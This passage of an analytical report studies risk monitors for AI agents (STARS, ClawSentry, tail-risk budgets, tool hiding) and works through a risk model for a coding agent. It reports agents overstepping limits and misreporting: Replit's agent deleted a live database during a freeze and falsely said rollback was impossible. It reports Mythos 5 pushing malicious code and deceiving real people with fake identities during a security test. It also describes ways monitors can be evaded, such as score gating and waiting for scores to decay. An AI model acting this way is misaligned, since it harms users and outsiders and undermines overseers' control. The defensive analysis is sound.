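- origin (O): how untrustworthy the sources of earlier tool results are
- earlier steps (E): how much risk has built up during the run
- untrusted data (U): whether data from an untrusted source is flowing into a dangerous action, such as running code

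None of the signals records whether a backup exists or whether anyone can review the action.

STARS starts with the request and arguments, then adds up to 0.25 for the other three signals. With the default weights, the formula is:

context score = 0.68I + 0.32A + 0.25g(0.35O + 0.47E + 0.18U)

The factor g is a gate with a minimum of 0.08. It is high when the skill suits the user's request. STARS then rescales both scores, using the range of values in a set of validation data, and takes a weighted average:

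combined score = 0.55 × (fixed score − 0.102)/0.300 + 0.45 × (context score)/0.320

### One call in two contexts

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a set-up script for a project that a user asked it to set up. The skill that runs the script has the highest fixed score, 0.40. We can compare a context where the owner's team wrote the script with one where the agent has just downloaded it from a page that a stranger recommended. The signal values in this example are invented, and the gate is fully open.

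| | Team's script | Downloaded script |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0 | 0 |
| Arguments | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Origin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Earlier steps | 0 | 0.5 |
| Untrusted data | 0 | 1 |
| Context score | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Combined score | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The default settings hold a call for review at a score of 0.10 and block it at 0.70. The fixed score alone contributes about 0.55, so every use of this skill would at least need a review, and the context would affect only whether it is blocked. Zhang and colleagues also tried limits of 0.60 and 0.75. With those, the team's script would run and the downloaded one would be blocked.

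The gate could be a weakness because it lowers a tool call's score when the request and the skill do not match, and an agent following an attacker's instructions is likely to use tools that have little to do with the user's request. In such a mismatch, g may fall to 0.08, which reduces the downloaded script's score from 0.80 to 0.61.

### What the STARS benchmark found

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 skill calls, many of them variations written by a language model. One test set of 450 calls contains the same kinds of attack as the training data. Another set of 450 covers only one kind of attack, which the training data left out, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The table shows how many high-risk calls a reviewer would find by checking the 45 highest-scoring calls in each set.

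| Ranking method | Familiar attacks (76 high-risk calls) | Hidden instructions (164 high-risk calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 8 | about 16 |
| Fixed score | about 9 | about 4 |
| Context score | 8 | 24 |
| Combined score | 9 | 25 |

Context added almost nothing for familiar attacks. It helped much more with hidden instructions, where the fixed score did worse than chance. Even then, 20 of the 45 calls at the top of the combined ranking were not high-risk, and a reviewer who checked only those 45 would miss 139 high-risk calls.

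The results also depend heavily on the choice of limits. On the hidden-instruction set, a strict setting caught 52 percent of malicious calls but blocked 34 percent of harmless ones. A lenient setting with the same ranking blocked no harmless calls but caught only 16 percent of malicious ones.

### Fast rules before slower checks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, use a score mainly to decide which calls deserve a closer look. Their monitor rates the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command, and keeps only the highest of the three. This avoids counting one danger three times because it shows up in three places. In the high-security setting, the score is:

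(0.40 × highest rating + 0.25 × recent activity + 0.15 × distrust of the agent) × (1 + 0.70 × signs of injected instructions / 3)

Medium risk starts at a score of 0.50, high at 1.20 and critical at 1.80. If a trusted agent issues a command with a danger rating of 2, the score is 0.80, or medium. If the agent has also called the same tool ten times in five seconds, its recent activity is rated 2 and the score rises to 1.30, or high. Strong signs of injected instructions, rated 3, raise it to 2.21, or critical.

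Some rules override the score. For example, a high-danger tool acting on a credential is always critical. If the rules cannot settle a case, an AI model reviews it once. A few cases go to a second AI reviewer, which can read files and the run's history but cannot change anything. In one set of tests, the fast rules handled 8,310 events, of which 1,036 went to the first reviewer and 114 to the second.

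Across five agents, ClawSentry cut the success rate of attacks through malicious skills from 33.5–49.7 percent to 9.1–15.0 percent. The agents still completed 98.7 percent of tasks with clean skills. But much of this protection comes from parts of the system other than the scoring formula. In one test, removing the review of each skill before its first use raised the attack success rate from 12.7 to 23.7 percent, and removing only the memory of denied actions raised it to 19.3 percent. Wang and colleagues kept the scoring formula in both cases, so the results do not show how much it contributes.

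In the benchmark setting, high-risk actions stop counting toward the score after five minutes. A patient attacker could wait for the score to fall, much as a plant could hide accumulated risk by resetting its total too often. The monitor keeps its record of denied actions for the whole session, but that record does not help with steps the monitor allowed.

### A budget for the worst outcomes

An average can hide the few very harmful outcomes of an action that is usually harmless. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each step by its tail risk, meaning its worst plausible outcomes. Before a step, the system generates 200 possible outcomes and gives each a harm score. It averages roughly the worst 5 percent, giving the highest scores slightly more weight, and compares that average with what remains of a risk budget for the whole task.

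Suppose 188 of the 200 results score 1 and the other 12 score 25. The average is 2.4, but the tail risk is 25. That exceeds the default budget of 20, so the system rejects the step and asks the agent for an alternative. After several failed attempts, it ends the task. Scores from earlier steps reduce the budget, so an agent that has already taken risks is allowed less risk later.

This resembles a nuclear plant's limit on ICDP, which caps the accumulated probability of core damage. The budget of 20 worked well in the researchers' tests, but it does not correspond to any particular chance or amount of harm.

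Pan and colleagues compared their system with other defences on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o as the agent. Progent and DRIFT apply rules to tool calls, the Firewalls defence filters each tool's inputs and outputs, and AgentSentinel and GuardAgent check the agent's actions as it works.

| Method | Benign cases flagged | Risky cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-risk system | 36.68% | 3.93% |
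| AgentSentinel | 89.81% | 4.96% |
| GuardAgent | 65.07% | 5.04% |
| Firewalls | 47.21% | 12.74% |
| DRIFT | 69.40% | 15.81% |
| Progent | 37.28% | 46.51% |
| No defence | 43.26% | 47.51% |

The tail-risk system has the lowest figure in both columns. Each figure in the first column is 100 percent minus the share of benign tasks the agent completed, so it counts tasks that GPT-4o failed for reasons unrelated to the defence as well as false alarms. Even the agent with no defence, which has nothing to flag its actions, has a figure of 43.26 percent. The second column is the share of attacks that succeeded, so an attack that GPT-4o ignored without any help counts as one that the defence caught.

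OpenAI released GPT-4o more than two years ago, in May 2024. Most of the attacks failed against the newer GPT-5.2 even with no defence. The tail-risk system lowered that model's attack success rate from 6.78 percent to 1.36 percent, and its completion rate on benign tasks from about 77 percent to 76 percent. The relative improvement is still large, but the system prevents far fewer attacks on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4o. The system was also the slowest of the methods that the researchers timed, using 2.34 times the computation of an undefended agent.

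### What a score of 0.8 means

The downloaded script's score of 0.80 depends on the chosen weights and on rescaling to a particular set of calls, so it doesn't mean the script has an 80 percent chance of causing harm. Doubling every score and every limit would lead to the same decisions, but it would double any probability read from the score.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often calls with that score cause harm. To test this, an engineer would record the score of each call before it runs, find out which calls were harmful, and group the calls by score. Of 100 calls that score about 0.8, roughly 80 should be harmful, though the count would usually vary between 72 and 88 by chance. The test must include calls that the monitor would block, so the engineer has to run those in an isolated copy of the system to learn whether they would have done harm.

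The expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the observed rates. For hidden instructions, Zhang and colleagues report an error of 0.289 for the context score and 0.298 for the combined score, both almost 30 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report an error of only 0.10 for a combined score with 55 percent of its weight on the fixed score.

Both figures measure the scores against the benchmark's labels, not against actual harm. The researchers converted each call's label of allow, review or block to 0, 0.5 or 1, then adjusted that number using rules based on the type of attack, the permissions and the context. A score could be perfectly calibrated to these adjusted numbers and still be a poor estimate of how often calls destroy or leak data.

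### When harmful calls are rare

As with DreamGuard, most alarms are false when harm is rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor that performed as STARS does at its strict setting would catch 52 of the 100 harmful calls and block about 33,700 harmless ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the harmless calls in the benchmark resemble attacks more closely than ordinary calls do. But even a monitor that caught 95 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless ones would raise 999 false alarms for 95 real ones.

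For half of its alarms to be real, that monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need to run about 3,000 harmless calls with no false alarms, but the STARS set for hidden instructions has only 234 harmless calls.

A calibrated score also means something different when harm is rare. On that set, 36 percent of calls were high-risk, which is odds of 0.57 to 1. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance there, a call with that score would have odds of 4 to 1, about seven times higher. Where only 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, the same sevenfold increase gives a chance of about 0.7 percent. An owner would therefore need to recalibrate the scores with data from the agent's real work, which would contain few harmful calls to learn from.

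### Why added points can miss a dangerous combination

Adding points assumes that a feature contributes the same amount of risk regardless of which other features are present. A scorecard might give 30 points for deleting data and 20 for each other warning sign. Deleting a live database with no backup would then score 70, for the deletion, the live system and the missing backup. Deleting scratch files in a test environment would score 90 if the command was unfamiliar, the agent was unusually busy and the instruction came from an outside document. A reviewer who started with the highest score would look at the harmless deletion first.

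In STARS, contact with untrusted data can by itself add at most 0.06 to the combined score, even when a stranger's text goes straight into a command. The same problem makes fixed penalties unreliable for a nuclear plant with a diesel generator and a pump out of service at the same time.

Pan and colleagues multiply some factors rather than adding them. An ordinary internal email scores 21.6. Sending it outside the company raises the score to 38.9, and filling the internal email with personal data raises it to 54.0. Doing both raises it to 97.2, whereas adding the two increases would give 71.3. But the initial classification is crude. A tool named send_email starts at the highest risk level whatever the message contains, because "send" and "email" are both on the list of danger words. An AI model then adjusts the score.

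A combination can also be spread over several calls. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents to a stranger. A monitor that scores the two calls separately may flag neither. To catch this, a monitor has to track where the data went, as Google DeepMind's does.

### Scores and fixed prohibitions

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a risk score must not replace fixed prohibitions. For example, a company may forbid an agent to send personal data outside the company without explicit approval. The monitor should enforce that rule however low the score is. It should use the score to decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval or more detailed logging.

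One reason is that points can offset each other. A trusted source and a quiet history lower a score, but neither makes a forbidden transfer acceptable, and an attacker may be able to arrange both. Another is that attackers can try again. Surapani and colleagues make this point about filters for malicious text, where a failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable if it only affects the quality of an answer, but not if it allows an irreversible action. If each attempt had an independent 3.93 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

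ClawSentry partly follows this principle, because its AI reviewers cannot cancel a finding that the fixed rules mark as certain. The 30-day ceiling on a nuclear plant's calculated repair times is a similar fixed limit.

Fixed prohibitions also block harmless exceptions. They work best when they depend on facts the system can determine with certainty, such as the recipient's address or the credential in use. Surapani and colleagues consider how to calibrate scores an open question. They want tests to report wrongly denied actions and the number of approvals required from people, as well as the attacks prevented.

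### Hiding tools until someone authorises them

A monitor can also hide a dangerous tool from the agent until the agent needs it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a method that recalculates the list of available tools before every step. Engineers record what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The method looks for a short, low-risk sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, then shows the agent only the next tool.

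A risky tool stays hidden from the agent until the system has recorded the required authorisation. For example, an agent replying to a message cannot see the tool for sending email until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the authorisation is missing, the agent sees a tool that can obtain it. If no such tool exists, the method stops and requests help.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested seven AI models on 80 tasks, with three versions of an attack on each. When the method ignored risk and authorisation, the models made the dangerous call in 25 percent of trials. With the full method they never did, and they still completed every task that required a risky tool. The rates were identical for all seven models, so the list of tools, not the model's judgement, determined the result. The 25 percent also reflects the benchmark's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut.

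The protection depends on who can record an authorisation. When the researchers let the attacker's text mark a recipient as confirmed, the rate of dangerous calls returned to 25 percent. The method also does not stop misuse after a valid authorisation. The email tool may already be available when a message tells the agent to send its reply to a different address, and the method does not check the address. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that a risk level for each tool can miss danger that arises from a sequence of calls.

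Hiding tools works better for narrow tools than for broad ones. Surapani and colleagues point out that a shorter tool list leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before. A coding agent needs a command line for most of its work, which can run the tests or delete the database. To prevent the deletion, the agent's owner would have to withhold something more specific, such as the credential for the live database.

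## Two incidents in which an agent's settings mattered

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose online service builds software from a user's instructions, had access to a live database and deleted it. A year later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access for a security exercise, and some of them used it against people outside the exercise. In both incidents agents misbehaved, and their settings determined what they could damage.

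### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software, but the agent deleted the live database. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent's admission that it had violated his "explicit trust and instructions".

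On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data "from the production database", meaning the live one. He added in the same post, which LatestLY reproduces, that Replit had started over the weekend to separate development and production databases automatically. Before that, an agent working on an unfinished version of Lemkin's application could change the live data.

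The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which could still write to the database during the freeze. Tom's Hardware took Masad's response to mean that future freezes would hold.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, could not work. Lemkin later posted that the rollback did work. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Masad said that Replit had backups. Some accounts still wrongly describe the data loss as permanent, including OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident record with AI-generated text.

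Fortune lists three changes that Replit made or began afterwards: separate databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. All three change the agent's surroundings, so they can help even if the agent behaves no better.

| Configuration fact | Who could have known beforehand | Could a machine have read it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
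| The agent could write to the live database | Replit | Yes, from the database address and the agent's permissions | Made the deletion possible |
| Replit did not automatically separate test and live data | Replit | Yes, by comparing the addresses that the two versions used | Exposed live data to development work |
| The freeze was an instruction, not a lock | Replit; Lemkin apparently expected it to hold | Yes, by checking whether the agent still had write access | Left the command free to run |
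| A backup existed and rollback worked | Replit; Lemkin learned it afterwards | Yes, though only a trial restore proves that a backup works | Limited the harm |

The command was dangerous because the agent had write access to live data and no lock enforced the freeze. The same command would have been harmless on a separate test database, and a real lock would have stopped it. The data would have been permanently lost only if the rollback had also failed.

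The agent added two risks by running a destructive command against instructions and then giving false information about a safeguard. A user who believed that information might have given up on data that was still recoverable. A risk monitor that relied on the agent for the state of the backup would have made the same mistake, so monitors should get the backup's state from the backup system.

### The security exercise that reached real people

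UK AISI asked agents to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. It ran this exercise 122 times, with seven models and two versions of the network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*), took 17 of those actions.

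In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also sent deceptive messages to real people. The maintainer refused the code and UK AISI found no resulting harm, but its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) still calls the incident serious.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

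| Configuration fact | Known beforehand? | Could a machine have read it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet access was on | Yes, a deliberate choice | Yes, from the network rules or by testing the connection | Put real people within reach |
| The developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity, were off | Yes, a deliberate choice | Yes, from the model's access settings | Removed a safeguard |
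| No monitor built for the exercise watched it live | Yes | Yes, from a list of active monitors | Let the activity continue for days |
| The instructions did not forbid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) | Yes, but staff did not see a need for it | Partly: software can read the text but may not notice what is missing | Left a limit unstated |
| Some prompts wrongly made the task look impossible within its limits | Apparently not | Only by checking that the intended solution worked | May have encouraged other routes |
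| Earlier agents had left usable accounts and instructions online | No | Partly, by searching for traces of earlier runs | Helped later agents |
| The model was Mythos 5 | Yes, but not how it would behave here | The version, yes; its tendency to attack outsiders, no | Made an attempt more likely |

An outsider could be harmed only if the agent tried something harmful, the internet connection carried it, the remaining safeguards failed to catch it, and it worked on the target. In a fault tree, switching off the classifiers sets "the classifier fails to block the attack" to TRUE. Cutting the agent off from the internet sets "the attack reaches an outsider" to FALSE, if the connection is really closed.

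That last condition failed in a separate group of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let Claude models gain unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, the instructions said there was no internet access. A risk monitor that took the setting from those instructions instead of testing the connection would have wrongly recorded it as closed, much as a nuclear plant's monitor shows a failed pump as available when nobody has entered the failure.

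### How much was the model's own conduct?

The 122 runs allow a rough comparison of the models, because all seven had live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included any, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models did. Internet access alone therefore does not explain the attacks.

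The comparison is imperfect because only some runs had the faulty prompt. But the fault can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because UK AISI found them even in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI says the instructions also set limits, identifying the networks the agents could attack and naming several systems as out of scope.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack offline to study the conduct more closely. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses to its tool calls.

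First they replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the real people involved. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays.

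When the researchers also added a section ordering the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12 percent). The order had a large effect, while facts about the target had none. But with so few replays, the true rate could be as high as 28 percent, using the same kind of upper limit as for a redaction tool. The order is much weaker protection than a fixed prohibition enforced by a program outside the model. It might have worked better in the user's instructions, where such limits normally appear, than in a summary.

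Mythos 5 often justified itself with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

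The model's answers also got worse as the attack went on. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although another model judged that the tool results in 18 of the 25 runs suggested the maintainer was real. A monitor that asks the agent whether its target is real could get its least reliable answers when the danger is greatest. It would do better to check the address to which a tool call sends data.

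### How newer models behaved

In the replays, Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but the other newer models did less well. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, often continued in situations where it said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Each starts with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge, and the researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

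| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
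| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-6 Astra attacked far more often than the two older OpenAI models, so newer models were not always safer. However, in 89 percent of its runs it reasoned that the tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on a real network.

The last column helps separate conduct from settings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked impractical. An owner who gave it a working account and a faster connection might remove the obstacle that kept its rate low. Opus 4.8's rate could also be too low, because most of its runs ended early at the limit on how much text the model can handle.

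Later Claude models did better than Mythos 5, which may be because they are safer or because they are better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, and the later models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

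A model's attack rate also depends on where the run starts. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack in the new scenarios, but both often continued one when a replay started them partway through. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since an agent in a replay counts as continuing the attack even if it only prepares the next step. Still, a risk monitor that assigned each model a single rate would probably underestimate the danger once an attack was under way.

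### What looks obvious afterwards

Software developers have long kept test and live databases apart, so Replit could reasonably have foreseen the danger. The UK AISI case is harder to judge. Internet access let agents download the tools they needed, and the institute says its settings were common in tests of advanced models. It had accepted the risk with earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The first three rows of the second table would have been much the same before many harmless tests. The model version had changed, and nobody had yet measured how often the new model would attack outsiders.

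Both tables also benefit from hindsight because they include only facts that turned out to matter. Someone listing settings in advance would have had to choose from hundreds, and might easily have left out online accounts that earlier agents had abandoned.

### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

The Replit deletion is a single event. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents had write access to live databases and for how long. Press coverage can't provide these figures, because journalists don't report on agents that leave databases alone.

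For UK AISI's exercise, we do know the total number of runs, so we can calculate a rate of 21 percent (nine of 43). If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise would probably lie between 10 and 36 percent. But they were not fully independent, because later agents found and used public instructions that one agent had left for reusing its accounts. The range should therefore be wider, and it applies only to a difficult hacking task with open internet access and the classifiers off.

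The absence of harm is weak evidence too. Even if the ten runs with unsanctioned actions were independent and equally dangerous, ten harmless outcomes would be compatible with a chance of harm as high as 26 percent per run. The institute says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

The results also do not give a rate for ordinary work. UK AISI stresses that the public cannot get these models in the configuration it tested, but iTnews reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the classifiers built into its public model, Fable 5. The absence of classifiers, unusual for the public, is therefore normal for those customers, though their tasks may be very different from those in the exercise.

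## A worked risk model for a coding agent

Suppose a company's coding agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, and the company wants to know how likely they are to permanently destroy its live database. The risk model below applies the nuclear method to that question. All its numbers are invented, and it covers only this one accident.

The company first has to define the accident, which here means that an agent destroys the live database and nobody can restore a copy less than a day old. A company that could not tolerate losing even an hour of orders would need a stricter definition, under which nightly backups would almost always be too old.

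### One initiating event and three safeguards

The initiating event is an attempt to run a destructive command that the task does not call for, such as deleting every table in a database. An agent makes such an attempt in one task in 10,000. Three safeguards can still prevent the accident:

- approval: a reviewer checks risky commands before they run, and misses a destructive one with probability 0.1
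- separation: the agent works on a test copy, but its command reaches the live database anyway with probability 0.05
- recovery: staff restore the database from a backup, which fails with probability 0.02

The accident happens only if all three fail, so the risk model has a single minimal cut set with four events. If the events are independent, the risk is:

0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁸ per task

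That is one loss in 100 million tasks. If someone leaves a credential for the live database in a project file, the agent is no longer separated from the live data. The risk monitor then sets "separation fails" to TRUE, which raises the 0.05 to 1. Suspending the backups likewise raises the 0.02 to 1.

| Configuration | Risk per task if failures are independent | Upper limit if the safeguards' failures may be dependent |
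|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Live credential within reach | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Backups suspended | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

The last column uses the same reasoning as Google DeepMind's bounds for tool calls. The safeguards cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails by itself. When everything is working, the most reliable safeguard is recovery, so the limit is 0.0001 × 0.02, which is 200 times the figure that assumes independent failures.

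The upper limit is the same with and without the live credential, because neither calculation counts any protection from separation. A monitor that displayed only the upper-limit column would therefore show no change when someone left the credential in the file.

### Causes that defeat two safeguards at once

Shared causes are easy to find in software. A reviewer may approve a deletion because the database address contains the word "test". If that address leads to the live database, the one wrong label has defeated both approval and separation.

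If the key in the project file also gives access to the backup storage, an agent could delete both the database and its backups. The risk when the key is in reach is then 10⁻⁵ per task, fifty times the figure in the table. The monitor can calculate this correctly only if somebody has linked the key to both safeguards, just as engineers at a nuclear plant link each component to the failures it can cause.

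Suppose that a shared cause disables all three safeguards for one destructive command in 1,000. This adds 10⁻⁷ to the risk of each task, so the total with everything working is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, eleven times the figure that assumes the safeguards fail independently. Nearly all of the risk comes from an event that is left out when we simply multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such shared causes (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

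The company's own experience can rule out the most extreme dependence. At the upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per task, the company would lose a database about every 50 days, so 150 days without a loss (about 1.5 million tasks) would be good evidence that the risk is lower.

### Daily risk and action levels

Multiplying the probability of a loss per task by 10,000 tasks per day gives the expected number of losses per day. With everything working, this is 0.0001, or one loss in about 27 years. With both safeguards out, it is 0.1, or one loss in ten days.

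The company can base its action levels on the added risk that builds up while a configuration lasts, as nuclear plants do for their repair times. In this example, the company takes extra precautions by the time the accumulated added risk reaches 1 in 1,000. It must restore the missing safeguard or remove the agents' write access by the time that risk reaches 1 in 100.

| Configuration | Expected losses per day | Added risk reaches 1 in 1,000 | Added risk reaches 1 in 100 | Limit after fixed rules |
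|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live credential within reach | 1 in 500 | 12.6 hours | 5.3 days | 24 hours |
| Backups suspended | 1 in 200 | 4.9 hours | 49 hours | 24 hours |
| Both | 1 in 10 | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours | No write access |

The last column adds two fixed rules. No safeguard may stay out for more than 24 hours, whatever the calculation allows, and agents lose write access at once if separation and recovery are both out. Like the 30-day ceiling on nuclear repair times, the 24-hour ceiling leaves room for error in the model, by a factor of two when the backups are suspended and a factor of five when a live credential is in reach. When separation and recovery are both out, the calculated limit is only 2.4 hours, so the ceiling adds no protection and the company needs the second rule. Touzet and colleagues found the same mixture of calculated risk and fixed limits in all five industries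 they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations.

Extra precautions could include a second reviewer. If the second reviewer also missed one destructive command in ten, independently of the first, the risk with backups suspended would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. The risk would not fall this far if both reviewers looked at the same misleading label, because they would tend to miss the same commands.

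The times in the table are based on a steady pace of work. If the company doubles the number of agents, it reaches each limit in half the time, so the monitor should count tasks instead of hours. With both safeguards out, the company reaches the first action level after 100 tasks.

These limits apply only to added risk, so the company must decide separately whether the normal risk is acceptable. That risk is one loss in 27 years, or about a 3.6 percent chance of a loss each year. A company that wanted to stay below 1 percent would need better safeguards even when everything is working normally.

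Stopping an agent usually costs much less than shutting down a reactor, which is a reason to set strict limits. But stopping an agent is not always safe. One that loses write access while moving data between two systems could leave both incomplete, so the company should let it finish or reverse the move first.

### Where the numbers could come from

Software can read most of the settings in this risk model directly, but none of the probabilities.

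| Number | How to estimate it | What software can read | After an update to the agent's AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive attempt, 1 in 10,000 | Run the agent on realistic tasks in an isolated copy of the system | The model version | Measure again |
| Approval misses it, 0.1 | Mix planted destructive commands into the reviewer's normal work | Whether the approval step is on, and for which commands | Measure again |
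| Separation fails, 0.05 | Try to reach the live database from the agents' workspaces | Credentials, database addresses, network rules | Test again, with the new model looking for a route |
| Recovery fails, 0.02 | Restore backups on a spare machine | Time of the last backup and of the last successful trial restore | Keep the old figure unless an agent can reach the backups |

Public incident reports are more useful for learning what kinds of accident to include than for estimating the first number. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks they came from, so they don't give a failure rate.

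The number of test runs is known, but the number of failures counted depends on how well someone looks for them. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its test runs and treats the results as lower bounds, since the monitor can miss cases. The US standards agency NIST likewise warns that its cheating figures reflect what its review tool detected and are not a definitive measure of any AI model's behaviour.

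*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The paper's own audit examined 1,518 runs of hacking tasks individually and found that, under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all logs and the second is a share of successful runs. Even so, a company that relied on a quick automated search could enter a rate that was far too low in its risk model.

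### How many trials a rare failure needs

The company can test its agents and safeguards and calculate an upper limit on their failure rates, the same way as for a redaction tool. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of destructive attempts is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials with no such attempt.

| Claim to support with 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
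|---|---|
| Approval misses fewer than 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Separation fails less than 1 time in 20 | 59 |
| Recovery fails less than 1 time in 50 | 149 |
| An agent attempts destruction in fewer than 1 task in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| A task destroys the database less than 1 time in 100 million | about 300 million |

The testing in the last row would take the company 82 years of normal work. Splitting the accident into four events makes the testing feasible, but it relies on the model's assumption about how those events are related. If the company measures each safeguard separately, it learns nothing about shared causes of failure.

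Even 30,000 trials may not be enough. In that many trials, an agent whose true rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would make about three attempts on average, with only a 5 percent chance of making none. If the agent made one attempt, the company would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The company can expect to pass with the first 30,000 trials only if the agent is much safer than the claim requires. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance of making no attempts in those trials.

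The trials must also be relevant, meaning that the agent could reach a database and had some reason to change it. If one task in twenty is relevant, the company needs 600,000 ordinary tasks, or 60 days of work, to collect 30,000 relevant ones. It must then search them all for destructive attempts, including those that a safeguard stopped. If the search finds only 80 percent of such attempts, the company needs 37,500 relevant trials.

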